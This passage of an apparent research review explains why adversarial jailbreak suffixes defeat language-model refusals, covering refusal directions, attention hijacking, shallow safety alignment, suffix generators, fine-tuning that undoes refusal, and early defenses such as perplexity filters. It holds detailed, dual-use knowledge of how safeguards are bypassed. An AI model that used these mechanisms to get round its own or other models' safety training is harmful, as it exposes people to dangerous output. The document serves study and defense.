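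They described each combination by three quantities. Let a be the activation at the end of the request without a suffix, b the activation with the suffix, and v the refusal direction.

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, which measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself.
- Suffix push is a · v − b · v, which measures how far the suffix reduces that.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of b − a that is at right angles to v, which measures how much else the suffix changes.

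In the two-entry example, with v = (1, 0), suppose a suffix moves the activation from (6, 2) to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is 6, the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success from all three quantities together. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the regression has the form

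log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × connectivity + β₂ × push + β₃ × shift + other terms

The other terms let the quantities affect one another and some requests and suffixes have unusually high or low success for unknown reasons. The researchers rescaled each quantity so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average.

| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
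| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by these quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The coefficient of 3.05 for Qwen means that a push one standard deviation stronger multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, if the other two quantities are at their averages. This would raise a 2% chance of success (odds of about 0.0204) to about 30% (odds of about 0.43).

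Push has the largest coefficient in every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity matters more. This fits Vicuna's weak safety training. How strongly harmful requests activate the refusal direction varies more in Vicuna than in the other models.

The separate coefficients are hard to interpret because the quantities overlap. Ball and colleagues found that refusal connectivity alone predicted success only in Vicuna. In the joint regression, it was also associated with less success in Qwen and Llama 2. This is probably because the joint regression compares requests that receive the same push. If two requests start with refusal signals of 6 and 9 and a suffix pushes both down by 4, they end at 2 and 5, and the model is more likely to refuse the second. Success seems to depend on how much of the refusal signal is left after the push.

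Orthogonal shift also looked more important when considered alone. A larger shift was associated with more success in all four models, but with push held constant, the effect was small, and it was negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that change the activation a lot tend to change it in many directions at once, and most of the benefit to the attacker seems to come from the change along the refusal direction.

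The meaning of a request made little difference to whether a suffix worked on it. Ball and colleagues measured how similar each request was to the one the suffix was made for, using both the model's own activations and a separate model for comparing sentences. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity, measured with the model's own activations, roughly doubled the odds of success, while the same increase in push multiplied them by 21. A suffix made for a request about fraud is therefore only slightly more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons. This makes it unlikely that each topic has its own weakness, and agrees with Meade and colleagues' evidence that suffixes work across very different kinds of request.

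The results for Llama 3.2 are much less clear. The three quantities explain only 19% of the variation, compared with 66% when the regression also includes the unexplained differences between individual requests and suffixes. Some of what makes a suffix work on this model must lie outside the three quantities. The model could have a second weakness, or the single direction could be a poor summary of how it refuses. Successes were also rare, which makes any pattern harder to find.

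Suffixes made for Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked much better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. In the transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, success was again associated with a stronger push and weaker refusal connectivity. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, none of the quantities had a significant effect, probably because almost no suffix worked. One would expect this asymmetry if both models refuse in a related way but Llama 3.2 needs a stronger push. A suffix strong enough for Llama 3.2 would then often be more than strong enough for Qwen.

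All these results are correlations, and the researchers measured the push just before the model begins its answer. A strong push could therefore be little more than an early sign that the model is about to comply. The experiments that removed or added the refusal direction reduce this concern because they changed refusal directly. But the regression doesn't explain how a nonsensical suffix produces the push.

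*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared several types of successful jailbreaks and found that most models represented the requests as less harmful at the end of the instruction. The reduction was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B, another open chat model. Jailbreaks that work on MPT-7B may therefore rely more on other mechanisms, such as strengthening the model's tendency to be helpful.

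### The last tokens before the answer

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the route by which a suffix has its effect. They worked mainly with Gemma2-2B and the 1,200 suffixes described earlier, which varied widely in how many of the 741 requests they worked on. (The suffixes came from only 300 searches, because the researchers also kept strings from intermediate steps. Some of them are therefore close relatives, and the collection is less varied than its size suggests.)

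To find which connections jailbreaks need, the researchers first took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention between the suffix and one later part of the text at a time, a test called attention knockout. Nearly all the jailbreaks failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the other connections, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the answer, stopped them only occasionally.

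The search rewards only the opening words of an answer, but the suffixes it finds do more than make the model open with agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by writing an agreeable opening into the answer themselves and blocking the same connection again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed. Suffixes also made answers with a prewritten opening more harmful than meaningless filler did.

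A second experiment tested whether the effect on the template tokens is enough to cause a jailbreak. The researchers formed 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They ran the failed attack but replaced the attention output at its template tokens with that from the successful one. In most cases, the failed attack then succeeded, even though the text still contained the failed suffix. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the answer raised the success rate slightly. In this model, most of a suffix's effect is therefore already present in the few template tokens before the answer begins.

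*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) helps explain why the template tokens that open the assistant's turn matter so much. In its experiments, the internal signs that a text is harmful were clearest at these tokens and much weaker at the words of the answer itself. The suffix apparently acts where the model's assessment of harm is easiest to detect.

### Dominance and universality

To measure how far a suffix crowds out the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into the contributions of different parts of the text. If Y is the total output and Yₛ is the part from the suffix, the suffix's dominance score is

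dominance = (Yₛ · Y) ÷ (Y · Y)

The dominance scores of all parts of the text add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance score is then (3 × 4 + 1 × 0) ÷ 16, or 0.75, and the request's is 0.25.

Adversarial suffixes had dominance scores about 1.5 times those of other text of similar length, such as random words, formatting instructions and hand-written commands to comply. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade in fairly early layers and had almost disappeared in the later ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking". Arditi's group had seen the same pattern in the eight heads of Qwen 1.8B, and Ben-Tov's group found it in a different model and with many suffixes.

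More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. For 350 suffixes, the researchers averaged each suffix's dominance over a set of harmful requests and compared it with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix worked. The rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where the relationship was strongest. They chose this layer using a separate set of requests, so the figure isn't just the result of picking the best layer afterwards. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62.

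To check that the correlation was not just a by-product of success, Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the comparison using only attempts that the model refused. Among these failed attempts, suffixes that worked on many other requests still had higher dominance. This is good evidence that dominance helps make a suffix universal, rather than resulting from success. However, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much unexplained, and some suffixes with high dominance worked on few requests.

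Dominance plausibly also produces universality. If little information about the request reaches the template tokens, it matters less whether the request is about fraud or weapons, so the suffix doesn't have to overcome refusal separately for each topic. The model can still get the information it needs to answer later, because every word of the answer can draw on the request through attention. This explanation also fits Ball and colleagues' finding that similarity between requests hardly matters.

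If a suffix's dominance causes jailbreaks, reducing it should prevent them. To test this, the researchers weakened the connections from the user's text to the template tokens, cutting the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their strength. They did this for every prompt, harmful or not, without marking which words belonged to a suffix.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in knowledge test score |
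|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 points |

Scores on a test of general helpfulness also fell by about one to two points. The starting rate is 60% for all three models because the researchers built each test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases. The fall from 60% to 9% is therefore evidence that the mechanism matters, but 9% is not an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. The researchers did not test an adaptive attack.

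### Why the first words matter so much

The two accounts fit together as one sequence. A suffix takes over attention at the template tokens, so less information about the harmful request reaches them. Activity along the refusal direction depends on that information, so it falls. The model then starts its answer as it would for a harmless request. Arditi's group observed the change in attention and the fall in the refusal signal together, but only for one suffix. Ball and colleagues measured the push away from the refusal direction in four models but did not trace its source. Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the suffixes' effect to attention but left its relation to refusal directions to future work. The combined account is plausible but has less direct support than either of its parts.

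A model that has started to help with a crime could still stop after a few words, so a suffix that only affects the start of its answer shouldn't be enough. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and has much less effect on the rest, a problem they call shallow safety alignment.

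They compared two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, with the base models from which developers had made them. They had harmful answers to 330 requests, and at each position k in an answer they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

difference at k = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × log(p(t) ÷ q(t))

where p is the probability from the safety-trained model and q the probability from the base model. This is zero if the two models agree. If there were only two possible tokens, a refusal and an agreement, and the trained model gave them 99% and 1% while the base model gave them 10% and 90%, the difference would be about 2.2. The measured difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

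A model can appear safe with so little training because, once it begins a refusal, it usually continues it, even without safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two standard refusal phrases. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing do not usually go on to help.

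Standard training does little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. The example answers that people write do not begin with instructions for a crime and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it writes after one.

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of a harmful start multiplied by the chance of continuing after it. If these are 0.1% and 90%, the chance of a harmful answer is 0.09%, and the model looks very safe. If a suffix raises the chance of a harmful start to 90%, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 81%, although the chance of continuing hasn't changed. This is why the 2023 search could succeed by aiming only for an agreeable opening.

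Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by making the training deeper. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that often began harmfully and switched to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, which fell only slightly.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the answer with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
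| Starting the answer with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix search, requests from the 2023 paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Suffix search, the 330 requests above | 36.5% | 18.4% |

One change to the training weakened several kinds of attack, which suggests that they share a weakness. But it was far more effective against prewritten openings than against suffixes. If suffixes worked only by producing a harmful opening, the success rates of both attacks should have fallen by about the same proportion. The unequal drop agrees with the knockout experiment, in which suffixes still mattered after the researchers had supplied the opening. Each word of the answer can also take information from the template tokens, so the suffix's effect on those tokens may continue to influence the answer after it has started.

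Shallow safety training also affects newer models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the effect of a standard form of preference training still faded after the opening tokens. By the paper's measure, training on a staged sequence of examples instead made unsafe words about three times less favored in total, and most of this advantage persisted well into the answer. The depth of safety training therefore depends on how developers train a model.

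### Signals that survive a successful attack

A suffix can work without removing every sign that a request is harmful. Arditi and colleagues noted that their result differed from Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023), which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. *HARC* (2026) supports this. It reports that a model can represent a request as harmful without activating refusal, and that different kinds of attack suppress the two signals in different combinations. It also found that signs of harm return while the model is writing its answer, but too late to change the answer.

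In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the surviving signals to particular attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B. They compared harmful requests that the models refused with successful attacks on the same requests, made with suffix searches and several other methods. In each model, about 20 heads that normally contribute to refusal, most of them in early layers, became much less active under attack. Another 17 to 19 heads, mainly in middle layers, responded more strongly to the attacks than to the plain requests.

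The researchers then suppressed the vulnerable heads with no attack in the text. Suppressing eight of them raised the rate of harmful answers from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2, while suppressing about 20 random heads gave rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Suppressing a few heads is therefore enough to jailbreak these models, although Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only through those heads. Only 176 of about 10,000 attempted attacks on Llama 3, and 378 on Llama 2, met the conditions for their sample, so the results describe the rare attacks that succeed.

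A suffix that suppresses refusal seems to prevent the signal of harm from controlling the start of the answer while leaving some of that signal in place. A developer could in principle use the remaining signal. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads these internal signals without extra training. On Llama 3 it performed about as well as a model trained to recognize harmful text, but it did considerably worse on Llama 2.

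### More than one refusal direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal is more complicated than the evidence so far suggests, and is not just a single signal that many suffixes weaken. Arditi's group obtained its direction from averages, which can yield only one direction for each layer and token. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradients to search for any direction that controls refusal. Removing the direction had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving ordinary answers unchanged, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests.

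They found whole regions of such directions. In a two-dimensional region, for example, there are two directions b₁ and b₂ at right angles, and every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ not negative

also controls refusal. They found regions with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though directions in the larger regions worked less reliably.

Five perpendicular directions may come from fewer than five separate mechanisms. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that one weakness in an image classifier can produce many perpendicular directions that all fool it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers, so the two were evidently connected.

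They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions in each model nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, although each new one was less effective than the last. On Gemma2-2B, removing more of them together steadily increased the rate of harmful answers, and removing four or more produced a higher rate than removing the original direction alone. Removing several directions that came from averages at different layers produced no such increase. This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has more than one component, even if the components are not equally important.

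To test whether text could affect the independent directions, the researchers ran a suffix search that also rewarded weakening one of them. The resulting suffixes did weaken it and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction directly. An attacker can therefore weaken more than one component of refusal. But because they designed the search to weaken this direction, the result doesn't show that ordinary suffixes do so. The researchers also used the same target answers to find all their directions, and acknowledge that this may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

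A repair that protects only the original direction might leave the others open to attack. How serious this would be depends on how closely the components work together. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond a model's abilities, and of questions too vague to answer. The directions were clearly different, and most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

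Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information. Removing directions showed a clearer difference. Without the direction for safety refusals, models rarely refused harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of impossible or unclear ones. Much of the variety in refusal may therefore come from requests unrelated to safety. For harmful requests, Joad and colleagues' results fit the original picture of one shared control better than the number of directions suggests.

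### Do different suffixes have the same effect?

The experiments with directions test how suffixes affect refusal, but researchers can also look more broadly for anything the suffixes have in common. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features activated by suffixes from different source models. On the overlap measure that Angell and colleagues used for lists of neighboring prompts, the average was 0.36 for two adversarial suffixes and 0.09 for a suffix and random text. If each list had 100 features, about 53 would be shared in the first case and 17 in the second. We would expect this if suffixes from different models exploit common weaknesses, which could help explain transfer. But adversarial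 suffixes also resemble one another on the surface, with odd punctuation and fragments of instructions. Comparing successful suffixes with failed ones from the same searches would better test whether the shared features cause the jailbreaks.

The common effect may also be broader than refusal. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured a large set of safety-related concepts and found that suffixes moved several models towards harmful concepts, including generating harmful content, revealing secrets and gaming the model that scores answers during training. These were the concepts that changed most in each model, so they provide little evidence about the typical concept. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a suffix changes only one refusal signal. It fits better with the orthogonal shifts that Ball and colleagues measured, which also showed that suffixes change much more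 than refusal, although those other changes predicted success less well.

Most of the detailed evidence about suffixes comes from models with no more than 13 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models supported refusal regions with more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more entries, which leaves room for more separate directions. If this trend continues at larger scales, small models would make refusal look simpler than it is in the systems most people use.

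The evidence also depends heavily on one family of attacks, the GCG search from 2023 and its close relatives. A search that optimizes for an agreeable opening may keep finding suffixes that exploit shallow training because those are the easiest to find. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that hand-written commands to comply were less dominant at the template tokens than GCG suffixes, so attacks with very similar effects on the answer can produce different patterns of attention.

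## 2024–2026: How many separate flaws lie behind the many working suffixes

Experiments on models' internals have not settled how many separate flaws suffixes exploit. Researchers can now produce thousands of working suffixes, but counting them does not settle the question either.

### Thousands of strings for one request

The 2023 search tries many candidate suffixes at every step but reports only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, kept all the candidates and tested them on 30 requests. For each request where the attack succeeded, an average of about 12,000 different suffixes worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and about 46,000 on a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. Testing every candidate instead of only the one with the lowest loss raised the share of requests to Llama 2 with at least one working suffix from 20% to 77%. The lowest loss is a poor guide because a suffix with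 a low overall loss can still have a high loss on the first word of the answer, which matters most.

These 12,000 strings represent far fewer independent discoveries. Each candidate differs by one token from the search's current suffix, so a single search produces many near copies.

Liao and Sun then trained a language model on successful suffixes for 318 requests so that it could write new ones for any request within seconds. They tested this generator on 100 other requests to Llama 2. The ordinary search had found no working suffix for 56 of these, even when they kept every candidate it produced.

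| Suffixes generated per request | Requests with at least one that worked | Average number that worked | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 4.5 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 93% | 6.9 | 6.9% |
| 200 | 99% | 11.0 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37.7 | 3.8% |

The 99% success rate is for a batch of 200 strings, about 11 of which worked on a typical request. The generator also succeeded on all 56 difficult requests, so the earlier failures on them were due to the search, not to extra protection. Increasing the batch from 200 strings to 1,000 more than tripled the number that worked, so working strings showed no sign of running out.

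Liao and Sun say the new strings cover new vulnerabilities because none matched a string from the ordinary search and they differed more from one another. The average edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, was 70 for a batch of 200 generated suffixes and 28 for those from the ordinary search. But edit distance only compares spelling, so very different strings could still exploit the same flaw. The universal perturbations for images were almost at right angles to one another and still exploited a common structure.

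The generator in *SALSA* learned from only 1,686 suffixes and never sees the request, yet the suffixes it produces still transfer. They must therefore follow some general pattern, because a generator would have nothing to learn if every working suffix exploited a different, unrelated flaw. However, a generator could also learn fifty patterns, so its success rules out thousands of unrelated flaws but not dozens.

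### When one shared suffix beats separate searches

In 2023, one shared suffix had worked better on Llama 2 than suffixes found by separate searches. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) made a similar comparison on Jev, a typed decision model introduced by TypeSafe in September 2026. Jev answers a developer's question about a document by giving a probability for each of a few fixed options. It writes no text, so it has nothing to refuse. A suffix succeeds here by flipping a correct and confident answer, such as "yes" to the question of whether a news text is about sports. The researchers barred words related to the subject of the question from the suffixes, so the correct answer stayed the same.

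They used nine collections of documents, each with its own question. In each collection, they searched for a separate suffix for each of 20 documents. They also searched for one suffix per collection using 10 other documents, then tested it on up to 30 documents not used in the search.

| Documents | Flipped by separate searches | Flipped by one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 65% | 57% |
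| News | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 63% |
| Community questions and answers | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of research papers | 40% | 10% |
| Online forum posts | 55% | 42% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 57% |
| Full research papers | 5% | 50% |
| All nine | 32% (58 of 180) | 43% (114 of 264) |

Without a suffix, or with a neutral note in its place, none of the 264 answers flipped. The shared suffix did much better in four of the nine collections and no better in the other five.

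Like Huang and colleagues' single-request searches, the separate searches must have stopped well short of the best string. One reason is that each could try only 2,000 candidates, and the number of successes was still rising at that limit. The shared searches could try 5,000 candidates, checking each on ten documents, and eight of the nine used about 3,000 or more.

Averaging over ten documents probably helps as well. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between repeats of the same query, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. Averaging ten queries would reduce this to about 0.01, so the search could detect smaller improvements. A search on one document can also focus on edits that suit only that document. Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so the 11-point difference doesn't measure the advantage of sharing itself. The results do show that one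 weakness affects many documents.

The weakness also extends across tasks, though unevenly. The suffix found on full research papers flipped only half of the new papers, but 90% to 100% of the documents in five other collections with different questions. Across all 72 transfers from one collection to another, the average flip rate was 18%.

### Two kinds of suffix in one model

Liu and colleagues conclude that these suffixes do not work as hidden instructions to give the wrong answer. Plain commands, including forged answers and requests to ignore earlier instructions, changed no correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. The suffixes from the search did not ask for a particular answer, and they depended on exact wording. When the researchers repeated the main test, the suffixes flipped 122 of the 264 answers (46%), but after small changes, such as deleting one key word or shuffling the order,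 they flipped at most 4%.

A further test suggests there are at least two kinds of suffix. The researchers added a warning to the developer's question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it. The warning cut flipped answers from 42 to 7 in four collections, but raised them from 80 to 148 out of 150 in the other five. The suffixes for those five share a pattern of words, and the warning contains some of the same words, which apparently strengthened the pattern.

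The two groups also differed when Jev answered the same question in a multiple-choice format. The suffixes for the five collections flipped none of the 150 answers, while those for the other four flipped about 30%. It's hard to explain both differences with a single flaw. The case against the suffixes working as hidden instructions is also weaker for the group of four, since one would expect a warning against instructions to stop an instruction.

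All nine searches started from the same short text, and the five similar suffixes kept its basic form, so these five are not independent discoveries of the same flaw. Searches from other starting texts might have found more kinds of suffix.

### Suffixes that carry ordinary features

Another possibility is that suffixes work by triggering a useful feature that the model learned in training. Such a feature would resemble the non-robust features of image classifiers, except that people might be able to recognize it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Unleashing the Unseen*, using only harmless requests and answers. They took ordinary requests and had a language model rewrite the answers as poems or as structured lists of points. They then searched for a suffix that made a model answer in one of these forms.

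On Llama 2, the suffix for structured answers also worked as a jailbreak. The table gives results for this suffix and several others. Some consist of ordinary tokens, while others are "embedding" suffixes, lists of numbers that match no real token, so only someone running the model can insert them. The last two come from a separate search that used harmful answers, and the researchers noticed afterwards that they also affected the style of harmless answers.

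| Suffix for Llama 2 | Harmless answers in the expected style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Structured points, tokens | 87% | 68% |
| Structured points, embedding | 98% | 99% |
| Poem, tokens | 87% | 0% |
| Poem, embedding | 94% | 4% |
| Bullet points, tokens, from harmful data | 78% | 78% |
| Storytelling, embedding, from harmful data | 24% | 94% |

Some adversarial suffixes clearly carry an ordinary feature, but the table is poor evidence that changing the format defeats refusal. The poem suffixes changed the format just as reliably and had almost no effect on safety. The storytelling suffix nearly always defeated refusal but produced its style in only a quarter of harmless answers. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that not every suffix has a visible feature. They selected examples that did, so the results don't show how common such suffixes are.

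Zhao and colleagues suspect that structured answers are special because harmful answers often consist of step-by-step instructions. A second explanation is that the structured suffix may influence the model more strongly. With the poem suffix, the model's final activation stayed very close to the one for the harmful request alone, with a correlation of 0.95. With the structured suffix, it was closer to the activation for the suffix alone, which agrees with the earlier finding that universal suffixes crowd out the request. If the second explanation is right, the flaw is that any strong enough influence can overcome refusal, whatever the format. Testing a poem suffix with an equally strong influence would help to decide between the two explanations.

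Developers can't remove a model's ability to write lists, because users need it, but they may be able to repair the flaw without doing so. Llama 2 could write poems on demand and still refuse harmful requests, so following a format doesn't rule out refusing. A repair would have to make refusal equally reliable when the model is writing a list.

This could be difficult to maintain, because later training can bring the problem back. Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's customization service to train GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless examples with structured answers. The model refused every harmful test request before this training and answered 72.7% of them afterwards. It answered 4.9% when trained on the poems instead, and 0.5% when trained on randomly chosen harmless examples. Again, the effect depended heavily on which feature the model learned.

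### Many attacks from few techniques

The same question arises for other kinds of jailbreak. One hypothesis is that most new jailbreaks recombine a limited set of old techniques, such as role play, encoding and changes of language. This is plausible because an attacker with only 20 techniques can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before varying the wording.

Several studies describe attacks in this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) distinguishes basic techniques, combinations of them, and the many variants produced by filling in the details of those combinations. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the attack conversations that annotators labelled used several techniques, and role play was the most common technique in these combinations. *RedDarwin* (2026) likewise found that a fairly small set of shared mechanisms connected a much larger number of different attacks.

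If the hypothesis is right, each new batch of attacks should contain fewer unfamiliar techniques than the last, until the number of known techniques levels off. Developers could then prepare for combinations of these techniques that nobody has tried yet. But the number would also level off if attackers mostly copied one another, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, found that many of them recycle fixed patterns.

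The number of techniques is also not a reliable count of flaws. Role play and a fictional story may exploit the same reluctance to break character, while a single technique such as translation might succeed for different reasons in different models. The survey's three main classes of attack are even less suitable for counting flaws, because they group attacks by how people produce them (with the model's output probabilities, with human strategies or with another language model) and not by why they work.

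### Different mechanisms or a common one?

Two studies from 2024 looked for common mechanisms inside models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made with 35 methods, on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. On methods included in their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

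Kirch and colleagues next trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. The probes were usually less than 70% accurate on the method they had not seen, and often did worse than guessing. They did consistently better only on Ministral-8B, which had little safety training. The researchers concluded that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

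*Understanding Jailbreak Success* computed the average change that each type of jailbreak made to a model's activity, then subtracted that change while the model answered other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. If the types had nothing in common, this should have done little beyond adding noise. But success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and on the type that supplied the change. Subtracting a random change of the same size left success at 57% to 71%. The change computed from optimized suffixes stopped every jailbreak in the test on all three models where it was tried.

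Neither result shows how many flaws there are. The probes may have learned to recognize methods instead of the reasons they succeed. On Qwen 2.5, the median success rate across methods was 10% and the highest was above 60%. With differences that large, a probe could do fairly well by identifying the method, which would be useless or misleading when the method was new. Kirch and colleagues also note that there could be common features their probes cannot detect.

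The intervention has the opposite weakness. The average change for any successful type of attack probably includes a drop in the refusal signal, so subtracting that change would restore refusal whichever flaw the attack exploited.

The attacks seem to start in different ways but share a final step. If so, a developer could try to protect that step, where one repair might stop many attacks, or deal with each starting point separately. The number of repairs needed depends on which approach is practical.

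### What a sound count would need

To count flaws, researchers need a rule for deciding when two strings exploit the same flaw. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks by the mechanism that gets past a model's safeguards, with fixed criteria for assigning an attack to a category and for splitting a category in two. Fixed criteria make a count repeatable, but a category that seems natural to people may not correspond to a single weakness in the model.

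A rule based on repairs would be more useful to developers, under which two strings exploit the same flaw if a change that stops one also stops the other. The change must be narrow, because making the model refuse everything would stop every string and suggest there was only one flaw. It must also fix the flaw completely, because a partial fix could stop one string but not the other, making one flaw look like two. The warning added to Jev's question was a rough test of this kind, and it separated suffixes that otherwise seemed to belong together.

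Researchers also need a representative sample of suffixes, which a search for broadly effective ones can't provide. The suffixes that Ball and colleagues made for one request at a time come closer to such a sample. Researchers must also count near-duplicates as one, so they can't simply use the thousands of strings that Liao and Sun collected from each search.

With a rule and a fair sample, researchers could estimate how many flaws they have not yet found. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited sample, and *STADS* (2018) applies their methods to software testing. One common estimate uses the number of species that appear exactly once in the sample, f₁, and the number that appear exactly twice, f₂:

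estimated total = number found + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Suppose that 200 independent searches each produce one working suffix, and that these suffixes exploit 12 different flaws, of which four appear once and two appear twice. The estimated total is 12 + 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 16, so about four flaws remain undiscovered. The chance that the next suffix exploits a new flaw is about the number of flaws seen once divided by the number of suffixes, or 4 ÷ 200 = 2%. If the researchers had mistakenly included ten near copies of every suffix, no flaw would appear only once, and the method would wrongly estimate that none remained undiscovered.

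Even a good estimate covers only the flaws that the search can find. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, looked for strings that make a model worse at ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic and following instructions. Their strings lowered the scores of four open models by 40.2 percentage points on average, but the amount of damage changed when a different language model proposed the candidate strings. A count based on a single search method may therefore depend as much on the method as on the model.

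The number of separate flaws may also not carry over to the next version of a model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training, training each one twice with the examples in a different order. They compared which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, most of them not optimized suffixes, got past each model's refusals. Success rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining data was the same but the random seed was different. Using different data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

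A correlation of about 0.8 still means that the models had much in common, partly because some jailbreaks are strong against almost any model. But the most effective attack often changed with the random seed. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A developer who had counted the flaws in one model would therefore have to recheck at least some of them after pretraining a new one, even on identical data.

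## 2023–2026: Repairs against suffixes and attacks that adapted to them

No one has established how many flaws make adversarial suffixes work, but researchers have been trying to repair them since 2023. A repair may act on the text of the prompt, the model's training or its internal activity. When a repair stops suffixes its designers never saw, what we can learn about those suffixes depends on which of these it acts on.

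The simplest repair is to block a list of known suffixes, but this gives almost no protection because generators like Liao and Sun's can produce new ones within seconds. A useful repair has to target some property that unseen suffixes share.

### Filters for improbable text

The most obvious shared property is that suffixes tend to be gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to detect this by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. For a text of n tokens,

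log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × sum over i of log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

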